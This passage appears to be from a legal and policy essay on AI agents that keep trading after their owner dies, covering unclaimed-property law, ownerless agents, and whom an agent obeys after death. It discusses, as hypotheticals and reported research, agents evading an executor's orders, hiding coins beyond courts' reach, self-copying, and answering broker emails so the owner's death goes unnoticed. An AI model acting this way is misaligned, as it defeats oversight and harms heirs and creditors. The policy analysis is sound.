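5. **The owner or an heir claims it** from the state, with proof of their right to it.

Most claims are small. Illinois returned $308 million in a year to more than 567,000 recipients, an average of about $540 each (Keane, 2026, *IL State Treasurer returns a record $308 million to people, businesses, nonprofits*). Ruth's account is worth more than 1,800 times that average. States also have an incentive to collect such accounts, since they can use the money until someone claims it, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2335 (Valencia)* (2026) acknowledges.

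When more than one state claims the same account, the rule for choosing between them comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Texas v. New Jersey* (1965). The Sun Oil Company owed $26,461.65 to about 1,730 people who had never collected it, mostly because they hadn't cashed their checks. Texas claimed the money, arguing that it had the closest connection to the debts. New Jersey claimed it because Sun was incorporated there, and Pennsylvania because Sun had its main offices there.

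The Court had already held that only one state could take any given item, and it wanted a rule that would cost less to apply than the sums at stake. It adopted Florida's suggestion, which gives the first claim to the state of the owner's last known address in the company's records. If the records show no address, or that state has no law for taking the property, the state where the company is incorporated may take it until a state with a better claim comes forward.

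Ruth's home state would therefore have the first claim to her brokerage account. If a cryptocurrency exchange had only an email address for a customer, the exchange's state of incorporation would probably take the coins.

### What counts as a sign of life

The dormancy period restarts whenever the owner shows an interest in the property. Under section 210 of the uniform act, Ruth could do this by writing to the broker, phoning if the broker kept a record of the call, logging in to the account, or ordering a change in its holdings. Any other act counts if it reasonably demonstrates that she knows the property exists.

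Automatic deposits and withdrawals at a bank or credit union count as owner activity if the owner authorized them in advance, but automatic reinvestment of dividends or interest does not. The reason may be that a regular deposit often comes from a job or a pension, which suggests the owner is alive, while reinvestment needs nothing from outside the account. But automatic withdrawals are poor evidence that the owner is alive. Under this rule, each automatic payment that Pia Farrenkopf had authorized would have restarted the dormancy period, even after her death.

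Some states count more automatic activity than the uniform act does. California's 2025 law on cryptocurrency accounts, as published by Counsel Stack, accepts any "recurring transaction previously authorized by the owner". If Ruth had once told an exchange to buy $100 of bitcoin every week, the purchases would keep her account active after her death until the cash ran out, even without an AI agent. Activity in one account also protects anything else she has with the same company. In Illinois, regular wage payments to a payroll card count as a sign of the owner's interest unless the card company charges fees for inactivity, according to FindLaw's *Indication of apparent owner interest in property*. A company that charges those fees therefore can't use the wage payments as a reason to keep the money from the state.

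#### Log-ins and trades by an AI agent

The rule on automatic deposits doesn't cover Ruth's brokerage account, because the uniform act limits the rule to banks and similar institutions. Her AI agent's trades would have to count as activity she directed or as acts by someone representing her.

A broker could easily conclude that the AI agent's log-ins count as Ruth's. If the AI agent is her tool, its log-ins are hers. If it is more like a human agent, the act presumes that an agent's actions are on the owner's behalf. That presumption doesn't cover a holder acting as the owner's agent, so the argument would be weaker if the broker itself ran the AI agent.

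A better argument against counting the trades comes from the official comment to section 210, which explains that signs of interest must be verifiable so that they show the owner is aware of the property. Ruth is dead, so she can't be aware of it. The rule on reinvestment also suggests that the drafters didn't want compounding alone to keep money from passing to the state. Ruth's accumulation mandate works much like a dividend reinvestment plan, so it would be odd if the dormancy period kept running under the plan but stopped when an AI agent placed the orders one at a time.

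A court that knew when Ruth died should therefore probably disregard every later trade. But it is hard to get the question before a court. The broker's records show daily logins, so neither the broker nor a state auditor examining those records would have a reason to ask whether she is alive.

### Ruth's account after three and five years

Suppose Ruth last logs in on the day she dies, nobody reports her death, and her state measures dormancy from the owner's last activity. The table shows when the state could claim the account if the broker accepts the AI agent's trades as hers.

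| After Ruth's death | Three-year period | Five-year period |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens in the account | Year 3 | Year 5 |
| The broker's own plan reinvests her dividends | Year 3 | Year 5 |
| The AI agent trades until its server shuts down in year 10 | Year 13 | Year 15 |
| The AI agent never stops trading | Never | Never |

At 5% a year, a reinvested account would hold about $1.16 million in year 3 and about $2.08 million in year 15. If a court later decided that the trades never counted, the broker would have missed its deadline by up to ten years. The uniform act lets states charge interest and penalties for late transfers. Brokers that accept AI agents would be wise to ask for clearer rules.

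For shares, the uniform act's three-year period begins when the post office returns a second consecutive letter to the broker. If letters keep arriving at Ruth's empty house and nobody sends them back, the period never starts, even without an AI agent.

A broker that doesn't send letters must email her within two years of her last sign of interest. If she doesn't answer within 30 days, the broker must mail her a letter. Suppose it emails her at the two-year mark, waits 30 days, and gets its letter back a month later. The state could then claim the account about five years and two months after her death, or about seven years and two months if the waiting period were five years instead of three.

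An AI agent can interrupt this sequence too. Its daily trades would keep postponing the email. If one did arrive, an agent with access to Ruth's inbox might answer it without intending to deceive anyone, because it could treat the message as a routine request from the broker to confirm her details.

An owner's death doesn't start the waiting period before an ordinary brokerage account is presumed abandoned, although it matters elsewhere in the act. A company that hears that a retirement account's owner has died has 90 days to try to confirm the death. A life insurer that checks its customers against the Death Master File, the Social Security Administration's list of reported deaths, can't ignore a match once it has validated the death.

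### Cryptocurrency on an exchange

The uniform act lists virtual currency as a kind of property but contains no special instructions for handing it over. In testimony on California's bill, published by CalMatters, a witness said that companies holding unclaimed coins didn't know whether to transfer the coins or sell them and send the cash.

California enacted a law on unclaimed digital financial assets in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *California Provides for Escheating of Digital Financial Assets* (2025). After three years without contact from the owner, an exchange must transfer the coins to the state in their original form. The state can hire licensed custodians to hold the coins, and must sell them between 18 and 20 months after the exchange reports them. Owners who claim before the sale get their coins back, and those who claim later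 get the proceeds without interest.

Alabama, Utah, Virginia and Maine enacted similar laws in March and April 2026, according to Alston & Bird's *What's UP with Recent Unclaimed Property Digital Assets Legislation?* (2026). All four require companies to transfer the coins in their original form unless the state orders a sale first. Virginia will keep the coins for at least a year before selling them, according to The Block's *Virginia to hold dormant crypto 'in-kind' for at least one year* (2026). Arizona also requires companies to transfer the coins in their original form. It has a reserve fund for income such as staking rewards, which are payments for helping to run a blockchain, according to CryptoSlate's *U.S. Virtual Currency Unclaimed Property Amendments*. Indiana took the older approach of requiring companies to sell the coins before the transfer.

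Early sales can cost heirs money. Suppose Ruth had left $1 million of bitcoin on an exchange, California sold it, and the price had doubled by the time her daughter made a claim. The daughter would receive $1 million, less the costs of the sale, for coins now worth $2 million. Delaware expressly bars owners from recovering any gain that occurs after a sale. Selling does protect heirs if the price falls, but a state that keeps the coins can give them what Ruth owned. Keeping them isn't always possible. Alston & Bird point out that custodians may not accept some smaller currencies.

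### Why the system can't reach self-custody

All these laws work by imposing duties on a holder. Ruth keeps her real bitcoin in self-custody, so no company has a duty to keep it for her or pay it to her. Her AI agent may have the key, but it isn't a person and can't be a holder. A state could order the company that hosts the agent to hand over its records, but the host only rents out a computer and may have no way to read the key.

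The new cryptocurrency laws don't change this. Virginia's law leaves out self-custody wallets, according to a news story republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. California's comes closest to covering them, with a rule for companies that have only some of the keys needed to move a customer's coins. Such a company must try to obtain the rest within 60 days. If it fails, according to KPMG, it must keep the asset until the missing keys turn up, which may never happen.

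A state that became the legal owner of Ruth's coins would still need the key, which it might obtain by accident. Suppose Ruth wrote her wallet's 24 words on a card and locked it in a safe-deposit box. The uniform act lets the state collect the contents of a box five years after the rental period expires, so an official could hold a card that controls $1 million. Taking custody of the card wouldn't clearly give the state permission to use it, but the state would have something to return to her daughter. If Ruth's AI agent kept paying the rent on the box, the bank would have no reason to open it.

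The AI agent could also bring the coins back within the unclaimed property system by moving them to an exchange to trade, which would make the exchange a holder. While the agent remained active, its trades would probably prevent the state from collecting the coins. If it stopped, the dormancy period would run and the state could collect whatever was on the exchange, but anything still in the wallet would stay there.

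### Amendments that would close the gap

States could start by extending the rule on reinvestment to everything an AI agent does. Only contact from a person would then restart the dormancy period, and log-ins and trades by software no longer would. Brokers that give AI agents separate accounts, as Robinhood does, could apply this rule easily. It would be harder to apply to an agent that uses its owner's password, because its log-ins look like the owner's.

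This change would also affect living owners. Alston & Bird warn that inactivity is a poor test for investors who buy an asset and deliberately leave it untouched for years. Someone who hires an AI agent to avoid thinking about money might not contact the broker for a decade. If a state relied on inactivity alone, it could take that person's property even though they were alive and content with the arrangement.

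Matching customers against the Death Master File would be much less intrusive, since most owners would never notice. A broker could do it once a year for every account that an AI agent can trade. The file occasionally includes living people, so a match should pause the AI agent while the broker investigates. It also misses some deaths, and would have missed Farrenkopf's because nobody had reported it.

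To catch deaths that nobody reports, the law could require anyone who uses an AI agent to confirm every three years that they are alive, in a way the agent can't imitate. Some pension schemes already require retirees abroad to return a witnessed certificate. Text messages and emails would work poorly because many AI agents can read and answer them. California's unsuccessful 2026 cryptocurrency bill, which CalMatters lists as held in committee that August, would have worsened this problem by requiring companies to send their warnings electronically and making letters optional. Current law requires a certified letter if the company has a valid address.

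The total time living owners spend on checks depends mostly on how many of them have to take part. If each owner had to complete a five-minute check every three years, Robinhood's first 150,000 or so customers with accounts for AI agents would spend about 4,200 hours a year on it. Requiring it of all 29 million customers would take about 800,000 hours a year, mostly from people whose own log-ins already show that they are alive. The requirement should therefore apply only to accounts where all activity has come from software for three years.

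Mistakes would be a bigger problem than the expense of the checks. If 1% of those 150,000 people missed a check because they were travelling, were in hospital or had moved house, 1,500 living owners would fail in each round. Pausing the AI agent would do most of them little harm, but transferring their shares to the state could mean a sale at a bad time and months of paperwork. Before any transfer, the law should therefore allow at least another year, with several attempts to reach the owner and a named contact.

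The named contact matters for owners with dementia, like Ruth. She might ignore the letter or be unable to follow the instructions for the check, and the state could then take the money that pays for her care. The uniform act already treats contact from an owner's representative as contact from the owner. If Daniel held her power of attorney, he could answer for her, as long as the broker also asked him to confirm that she was still alive.

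## Giving ownerless AI agents a new owner or suing the software itself

After a state takes over an unclaimed account, the AI agent that traded it may keep running. Ruth's agent could still answer her email and sign transactions with her bitcoin key from a server her family doesn't know about. One remedy is to give an ownerless AI agent a new owner, who would pay its taxes and be responsible for what it does. Another is to let courts act against the software itself.

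### Cowen's tax loophole

Ruth never meant to leave her agent without an owner, but other people might disown theirs on purpose. In *We’re putting chatbots to work; that ought to be taxed*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) asks why anyone would own an AI and pay tax on its earnings when they could program it to serve them, renounce ownership and enjoy its services tax-free. They could even deduct the AI's cost as a business expense first.

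Suppose a consultant's AI agent earns $50,000 a year from other customers. If the consultant owns the agent and pays tax at 30%, the government gets $15,000. If the consultant has disowned it, nobody files a tax return, and the agent can spend the whole $50,000 on running itself while it does the consultant's bookkeeping for free.

Cowen points out that better alignment makes this problem worse, because a disowned AI is useful to its former owner only if it keeps doing what that person wants.

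Renouncing ownership of an AI on paper might not avoid tax, because tax law often looks at who controls property and benefits from it. Hiding the connection between the owner and the AI would work better. Cowen considers taxing AIs directly, with a wealth tax if very patient ones accumulate too much. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, also think it may eventually become desirable to tax the resources that advanced AI systems accumulate. But a tax on an AI is hard to collect if nobody can find the AI or control its money.

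### Ownership by connection

In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), the law professor Frank Fagan starts from Cowen's worry but would use ordinary property law to give every AI an owner who can pay. If someone can trace an AI to its creator, Fagan would apply accession, the rule that new property belongs to whoever owns the thing it is most closely connected to. For example, a calf belongs to the cow's owner, and interest belongs to the owner of the money that earned it.

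Fagan imagines a company whose AI searches patents for gaps between existing inventions. The company has told the AI to make a profit. Without further instructions, the AI creates a second business, which sells medical software based on inventions the AI never reported to the company. Cowen suggests that nobody owns what an AI creates in this way. Fagan would give the second business to the company, because the business depends entirely on the AI the company built, and because companies would invest less in such systems if they could lose what the systems produced. Fagan concedes that the software's independence could support the opposite result, so the case for giving the business to the company rests on the argument about investment.

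Accession works well in Ruth's case. Her payment records and instructions connect the agent to her, and her rights passed to her estate when she died. The estate would also own any copies the agent made of itself and the returns it reinvested.

However, Fagan adds that if the company that created an AI has dissolved, the AI may count as untraceable and have no owner. This reasoning does not extend to human owners like Ruth, because tracing the agent to her also leads to her heirs.

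### Ownership by capture

An AI can become untraceable by accident, make an unmarked copy of itself, or have a creator who hides behind anonymous cryptocurrency payments. In these cases, Fagan would apply the rule of first possession, which gives property to whoever takes control of it first, as when hunters acquire wild animals. Control would mean decrypted access to the code, because that is easy to verify.

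The rule depends on the AI's location. If it is on a server that only one firm uses, Fagan would generally give it to that firm, as bees that nest on someone's land usually belong to the landowner. A cloud company would not get this priority, because it only rents out computers and has no special reason to put the AI to good use.

Hu and Fangting expect a capture rule to produce a market of bounty hunters. They note that a state can exterminate wild animals such as feral pigs but may have no way to shut down software on a blockchain.

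Capturing an ownerless agent would often be illegal today, because hacking laws forbid people to break into cloud accounts. Fagan replies that legislatures can change those laws. But someone trying to capture an agent can't easily tell before breaking in whether its owner is dead or just values privacy, and a broad exception for capture would also help thieves. A safer law would require a judge to approve each capture after a serious search for the owner.

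### What a bounty should pay

Suppose an untraceable AI agent causes $100,000 of harm a year. Capturing it would cost $60,000, and a new owner could put it to harmless use worth $40,000. Anyone who captured it would lose $20,000, so nobody will do it without help. Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay a bounty in such cases.

The table's figures are for a capture that happens at once and ends the harm. The bounty isn't a cost to society, since it only moves money from taxpayers to the hunter. The last column leaves out the cost of running the scheme.

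| Situation | Bounty at which a hunter breaks even | Society's net gain in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| One hunter, who keeps the agent | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| One hunter, who must delete the agent | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Three equally good hunters, and the winner keeps the agent | $140,000 | A loss of $40,000 |

With three hunters, each spends $60,000 for a one-in-three chance of winning, so the prize must be worth $180,000. Fagan recognizes that races can waste effort, but expects less waste when the slower competitors know they are slower and drop out. A government could also give one hunter an exclusive license for three months. If that hunter did nothing, the delay would cause $25,000 in harm, much less than the $120,000 that two unsuccessful hunters would spend.

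Bounties could also encourage people to release harmful agents. Someone who secretly kept the password to an agent could "capture" it for almost nothing and collect the money. Whoever pays the bounty would have to check that the person claiming it hadn't created the agent, which is difficult because the agent is untraceable.

### Why Ruth's heirs should come before a captor

Suppose Ruth paid for her agent's server anonymously in bitcoin. A stranger finds the server and breaks in on day 20. The agent seems untraceable to the stranger, but Ruth's daughter finds the server's address on her mother's laptop on day 60. If first possession applied, the stranger would own the agent and have the key to $1 million of bitcoin.

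Fagan discusses a distinction between lost and mislaid property that could help the daughter. A $20 bill on a restaurant floor is lost property, and a customer who finds it can usually keep it. A wallet left in the restaurant is typically mislaid property, which the restaurant holds for its owner. Fagan thinks untraceable AI is more like the $20 bill, because its creator can't find it again. But Ruth's agent is more like the wallet, because anyone who gains access to it will find her name, emails and instructions.

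Ownership should therefore depend on whether the captor finds evidence of an owner in the agent. If so, the captor should return the agent and receive a reward, as someone who rescues a ship normally does under the law of salvage. Ruth's daughter would gladly pay $60,000 to recover the only key to $1 million. If there is no such evidence and nobody claims the agent within, say, a year, the captor could keep it.

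The state could also become the owner by default, as it does with some property when the owner has no heirs. Fagan rejects this because legal ownership doesn't give the state control of the software, and without competitors the state would have little reason to hurry. But the state could own the agent and still pay hunters to capture it. In the example above, it could pay one hunter $60,000 and sell the agent for $40,000, for a net cost of $20,000, the same as under first possession. It could hold the sale money, minus the cost of the capture, for any heirs who appeared.

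### Arresting software as courts arrest ships

Under Fagan's scheme, somebody must be willing to own the agent. Leibo and colleagues want a remedy that works even if nobody is. They start from maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship when its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. The court arrests the ship, and if the owner doesn't come forward and pay, it can sell the ship or its cargo to settle the claim. Similarly, a court could seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software.

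They consider requiring every AI agent to have a responsible person or company, but argue that this fails when the owner has died or can't be identified. The argument is weaker when the owner has died, because the law already provides a successor.

Suppose nobody has opened an estate for Ruth a year after her death, and her agent sends faulty orders that cost a small cryptocurrency exchange $80,000. To sue the agent itself, as a claimant can sue a ship, the exchange would need an address for legal papers, assets within the court's reach and a way to stop the software.

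The address could come from an official register or from the agent's cryptocurrency wallet. In 2022 a New York court let a company notify unidentified hackers by sending a digital token to their wallet, with a link to the court papers. Ruth's agent could be sent a token too, but legal notice is supposed to give somebody a chance to respond, and this notice might not reach any living person. So the court should also order a search for her heirs.

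If the agent keeps $100,000 of coins on the exchange, the court can freeze them and award $80,000 to the exchange. It can't take the coins in Ruth's own wallet without the key. Leibo and colleagues suggest a "digital peculium" so that a court can always collect some money. In ancient Rome, a peculium was a fund that a master gave an enslaved person to do business with, and the master's liability was limited to its value. An AI agent would need registered capital or insurance. If Ruth had registered only $50,000 and the court could reach nothing else, the exchange would be $30,000 short.

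Software can be harder to stop than a ship because it can copy itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which an openly available AI model spread to every machine in an eight-machine network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivial to break into, so the result is weak evidence about well-defended computers, but it suggests that arresting one copy may not be enough. Leibo and colleagues want the companies that supply AI models to check a list of sanctioned agents and refuse to serve them, but an agent could get around this by using a model that anyone can download. Ruth's agent makes no copies, so the court could stop it by ordering its host to shut down the server.

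Selling the software would also give the buyer its memory, which contains Ruth's private conversations and possibly her bitcoin key. A court should take only what is needed to pay the debt and preserve the rest for her heirs.

The exchange may not need to sue the software. Creditors can generally ask a court to appoint someone to administer a dead person's estate, and then make a claim against it. Arrest would be most useful during that process, or if nobody could identify the agent's owner. Arrest is also fairer to heirs than first possession, because they keep whatever is left after the debt is paid.

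### Duties attached to an agent's assets

Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could recognize an AI agent as a legal person for limited purposes, without giving it human rights. A court could then fine it, order it to stop or require it to carry insurance. They would attach these duties to the agent's assets, so that a court could freeze or seize those assets. People and companies that materially helped to deploy the agent, or benefited from it, would remain liable for harm, especially if they had left out required safeguards.

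This could cover the exchange's missing $30,000. The exchange could try to recover the money from Ruth's estate, but that becomes difficult once the heirs have received and spent it. It could also sue the company that hosted the agent. If the law required hosts to check regularly that their customers were alive and this one hadn't, making it pay seems fair. A host that did these checks should owe nothing, because otherwise honest customers would end up paying for other people's agents. Ruth's daughter also benefits from the agent's earnings, but she should be personally liable only if she knew about the agent and let it run.

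Registration would make these duties easier to enforce. Blycha and colleagues propose a register that ties each AI agent to an identified person or company, and want businesses to refuse to deal with unregistered agents. An agent's authority could also expire at a preset limit. If Ruth had to renew hers every 90 days and didn't, her agent might still be running on day 100, but registered businesses would refuse its orders. This works only if enough businesses join, because the agent could still trade with the others.

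### Whether personhood would protect the people behind an AI

A common objection to making AI agents legal persons is that their deployers could use them to avoid liability. Suppose a company sets up an AI agent as a legal person with $5,000 and takes the agent's profits. If the agent causes $100,000 of harm and only the agent is liable, its victims can recover just $5,000.

Qu and colleagues raise this objection themselves, which is why they would keep deployers liable. Leibo and colleagues would require more capital, citing Salib and Goldstein's argument that an AI with property can be deterred because it has something to lose. A fine might deter Ruth's agent, since it would reduce the savings the agent was told to increase. But that instruction also gives the agent a reason to move its coins where no court can reach them.

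Fagan doubts that legal personhood would solve the underlying problem, because an AI could still do business through untraceable copies of itself and secretly collect their earnings, as a human tax evader might. This is a good reason to keep looking for the people behind an AI, but it doesn't justify ignoring money that a court can find.

Other proposals keep responsibility with people. *Operational Agency* (2026) treats AI as property and would use evidence of how a system operates to identify human fault. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes Baeyaert's argument for giving AI limited legal recognition while leaving humans ultimately liable. Baeyaert also notes that the EU has abandoned its proposal for "electronic personhood", and some US states have banned AI personhood.

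These bans need not stop courts from seizing an agent's assets. American governments already bring forfeiture cases against cars and cash without treating either as a person. A legislature could create a similar procedure for software and decide separately who else should pay.

Xu compares three ways to pay for the harm AI agents cause: making a human sponsor liable, requiring insurance, or having the agent deposit money in advance. Xu would rely mainly on sponsors at first and move gradually toward the other two. For agents that could outlive their owners, insurance or a deposit should be compulsory from the start, because a sponsor who has died can't supervise the agent. A deposit would still be available after Ruth's death, and an insurer liable for her agent's mistakes would have good reason to check every year that she was alive.

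## To whom an obedient AI owes loyalty after its owner dies

A court or an insurer can deal with harm that Ruth's AI agent has already done. Its designers also have to decide whom it should obey after she dies, when it controls $3 million and may be receiving instructions from several people.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is intent aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, even if it fails. In his example, an AI that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them is still aligned if the operator prefers oranges. The AI should also decide when to ask the operator by weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying the question would be.

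After day 0, Ruth no longer wants anything and the AI agent can't ask her. Designers could replace "wants" in Christiano's definition with "wanted" or "would want", but the agent would then act differently depending on which they chose. With "wanted", it keeps saving. With "would want", it might stop saving and put the money toward her funeral. The definition was meant for building an AI that doesn't work against the person using it, so it isn't surprising that it doesn't cover succession.

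### Five possible answers

Suppose Ruth's daughter writes to the AI agent on day 5 to say that her mother is dead and to ask it to pay a $12,000 funeral bill. On day 41, a day after the court appoints her executor, she orders it to sell the bitcoin. The table shows what the agent would do under five rules about whom to follow.

| The AI agent follows | Funeral bill on day 5 | Order to sell on day 41 |
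|---|---|---|
| Ruth's last order | Refuses | Refuses |
| What it predicts Ruth would want now | Probably pays | Sells if it predicts that she would agree |
| Her executor or heirs | Pays if an heir's word is enough, otherwise waits | Sells |
| The AI company and the law | Waits, unless the company's rules let it pay | Sells, because the law puts the executor in charge |
| Nobody, so it stops safely | Doesn't pay | Stays stopped, and the executor uses the key herself |

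Following Ruth's last order gives the worst results, since she is unlikely to have wanted her agent to refuse to pay for her funeral. But paying on day 5 is risky because a fraudster could send the same email. Waiting five weeks does little harm if the funeral home will accept payment from the estate.

### What a living owner adds to an instruction

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains that instructions to an AI usually have gaps for the same reasons that contracts do. People can't foresee every situation, can't describe some of them clearly, and find it too much work to write rules for all the rest. They also leave gaps on purpose, sometimes because they plan to renegotiate when they know more or expect a third party, such as a judge, to fill them.

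When Ruth ordered her AI agent to spend nothing until she said so, she planned to revisit the order. She didn't have to decide in advance what the agent should do if she fell ill or her shares doubled in value, because she could tell it then. Her death makes the order permanent, which she may never have intended, so obeying it to the letter is a poor way to be loyal to her.

Law and custom can fill some of the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that gets a reward for every box it carries across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase, knowing that the law and other people would treat breaking it as wrong. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn.

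Law and custom also continue after the owner dies. An AI agent with this ability could work out that people would condemn it for withholding money from a court-appointed executor. It could also keep up with changes in law and custom for decades, but it can learn little more about Ruth after day 0.

Custom can't settle personal questions, such as which investments Ruth would have sold first. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that somebody needs authority to decide what happens when a contract doesn't cover a situation, and that economists often assign it through ownership. On this view, Ruth's authority to decide such questions passes with her property, first to her executor and then to her heirs.

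Economists also consider selling the business to the agent, who then has a strong incentive to run it well. For an AI, the equivalent would be to give it all of its owner's values instead of one task. Ruth's AI agent could then fill every gap in her instructions itself, but she could no longer correct it if it had misunderstood her.

### The off-switch game after the owner's death

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simple model to show why an AI might let a person switch it off. In the model, a robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

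Suppose Ruth is alive and her AI agent is considering a new investment. The investment is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Ruth can tell which it is.

- **Acting alone** is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Asking Ruth** is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she vetoes the investment if it is bad.
- **Stopping** is worth 0.

Asking Ruth is worth 4 more than acting alone because her veto prevents an expected loss of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a human who always judges correctly is never worse than acting or stopping, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would turn out well or badly. But a robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by asking, and it does better to ignore a human who might make a mistake.

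Once Ruth is dead, the AI agent can no longer get the 6. If it asks her and treats silence as a veto, asking is worth 0. If it treats silence as consent, asking is worth 2, the same as acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that when the response is unrelated to the action's value, asking is never worth more than the better of acting and stopping. Acting is worth 2 and stopping is worth 0, so an agent that maximizes expected value will act without Ruth, for the same reason that it deferred to her while she was alive.

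The value of acting alone will probably fall below 2 over time, because markets, tax rules and the needs of Ruth's family will change, and the AI agent's information about her will go out of date. If the probability that the investment is good falls by 0.02 a year, acting is worth 2 − 0.4*t* after *t* years, which reaches zero after five years. Suppose the agent makes one such decision when Ruth dies and another on each anniversary. Its total expected gain peaks at 6 and is back to zero by the tenth anniversary. An agent that kept its original estimate of 0.6 would have no reason to stop.

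The table adds an executor who judges correctly 80% of the time.

| Choice | At Ruth's death | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act alone | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Ask the executor | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When Ruth dies, the AI agent does better by asking the executor than by acting alone if the executor is right more than 60% of the time. But the game scores results by what is good for Ruth. If she wanted her money to grow forever and the executor plans to distribute it, the agent would treat the executor's orders as mistakes and have a reason to evade them. Its designers therefore have to change whose interests it serves as well as give it a new person to ask.

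The person who takes over from the owner must also have sound judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. If Ruth's only heir were a small child, the AI agent should take orders from an adult with authority over the child's property.

The model covers only one decision and one human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human's response is the robot's only source of information, but Ruth's AI agent could also learn from her will, her letters and people who knew her. In the model, stopping does no harm, but an agent that stops might let the insurance on a building lapse. The model also leaves out the interests of her heirs and creditors. The annual fall of 0.02 is an assumption, and the true figure would depend on the decision. An agent's choice of a broad share fund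 might stay sensible for decades, while its guess about what a grandchild needs could be wrong within a year.

### Simulations of the dead as a source of orders

An AI agent that acts on what Ruth would want now can handle situations she never mentioned. It could predict her wishes from years of her messages, or consult a separate AI that imitates her. Leibo and colleagues imagine a family that talks for decades to a "generative ghost" of its late matriarch, an AI trained on her diaries, messages and videos. The ghost retells her stories and helps settle family disputes according to her principles. The researchers think the matriarch's great-grandchildren might come to see it as an ancestor.

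A simulation of Ruth is more dangerous when its answers count as orders than when they are advice her family can ignore, because Ruth can't correct it. If, while she was alive, the agent had wrongly predicted that she wanted to sell her house, she would have objected. After her death, a wrong prediction is hard to tell from a right one, and a confident agent has little reason to ask anyone else.

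The AI agent could also end up writing its own mandate. Suppose a simulation of Ruth starts with 1,000 messages she wrote. The agent consults the simulation ten times a day, and each answer joins the record it uses for later answers. After 100 days, half of the record would be simulated, and after a year 78% would be. If Ruth mostly wrote to the agent about saving, the first answers would favour saving, and later answers would build on them. The agent could then cite hundreds of statements by "Ruth" in favour of never spending the money, although she had made few of them.

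In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue that an AI built to satisfy living people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, because some are easier to satisfy than others. In their computer simulations, an AI's influence could change people's goals drastically even when it was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. They suggest fixed limits on how much an AI may influence people's values.

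These simulations were simple, so they are weak evidence of how much an AI would change a real person. But the argument is stronger for a simulation of someone who has died, if that simulation learns only from its conversations with the AI agent. A living Ruth would also hear from her daughter, her friends and the news.

People could manipulate a simulation too. An heir who chose which diaries to include could make it more generous, and a company that earned fees on the fund could make it thriftier. The family could reduce these risks by limiting the simulation to records from before Ruth's death and having someone with no stake in the estate choose them. Even then, the executor should treat the simulation's answers only as advice. They may help her understand an unclear note, but they can't replace a will that Ruth signed.

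### What AI companies' rules say about whose instructions count

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its general-access Claude models, lists three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators who build products on its models, and users. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, ranks the company's own rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'.

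If Ruth's AI agent runs inside a trading app, its principals under Anthropic's scheme are Anthropic, the app company and Ruth. Her death removes only one of them. Ranking these principals can settle a conflict between Ruth and the app company while both are giving instructions, but it doesn't identify Ruth's successor. In practice, the next person to type into her account, whether her daughter or a thief with her phone, may take her place as the user.

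The app company can best prevent this, because it can check a death certificate, pause the AI agent and make the executor the new user. It shouldn't rely on the model to work out from a conversation that the owner has died and who the executor is. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

AI companies could reasonably decide when an AI agent should pause, but they shouldn't decide what happens to Ruth's money. A company that charges for each month an agent runs has a reason to keep it running. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, reads Claude's constitution as generally putting Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users and operators. That priority may be sensible when a user wants help with something dangerous, but it isn't a good basis for settling an estate.

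The law is clearer about the money. When Ruth dies, the authority she gave during her life ends and her executor takes charge of the estate, so an AI agent that follows the law will usually follow the executor on questions of property.

### What a corrigible AI does without a principal

An AI that puts correction by its principal above everything else needs a rule for what to do if it loses that principal. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose training AI models so that their one overriding goal is to empower a designated person to guide, correct and control them. Such an AI would accept shutdown, explain its reasoning and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible. In one example, the AI removes a rusty nail from a garage wall because it might injure the principal. Potham and Harms call the principal's death "one of the worst case scenarios", because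 a dead principal can't correct the AI.

Harms has also described what such an AI should do if its principal dies unexpectedly. Normally, it should write a note explaining that it has no principal, in case it is wrong about the death, and then go dormant. If it was carrying out an order, it should finish that first. If the principal had told it to destroy itself, it should do so, and if the principal had named a successor, it should become corrigible to that person. Harms says it should do the same if the principal has been missing for a long time without explanation.

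This works well for an order that can be completed, such as buying bread. Ruth's accumulation mandate has no end, so an AI agent that had to finish it before stopping would never stop. A more sensible reading is that the agent should complete any trade in progress and start no new ones.

Some designs could make it harder for an AI agent to stop on its own. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) studies AI systems that should neither block their own shutdown nor force it, and should pursue their goals effectively until someone shuts them down. The shutdown command works like an emergency stop, and its value doesn't depend on the task. An agent built this way might wait forever for a command from Ruth. She could avoid this by giving the command in advance, for example with a 30-day timer, so that the decision to stop would be hers.

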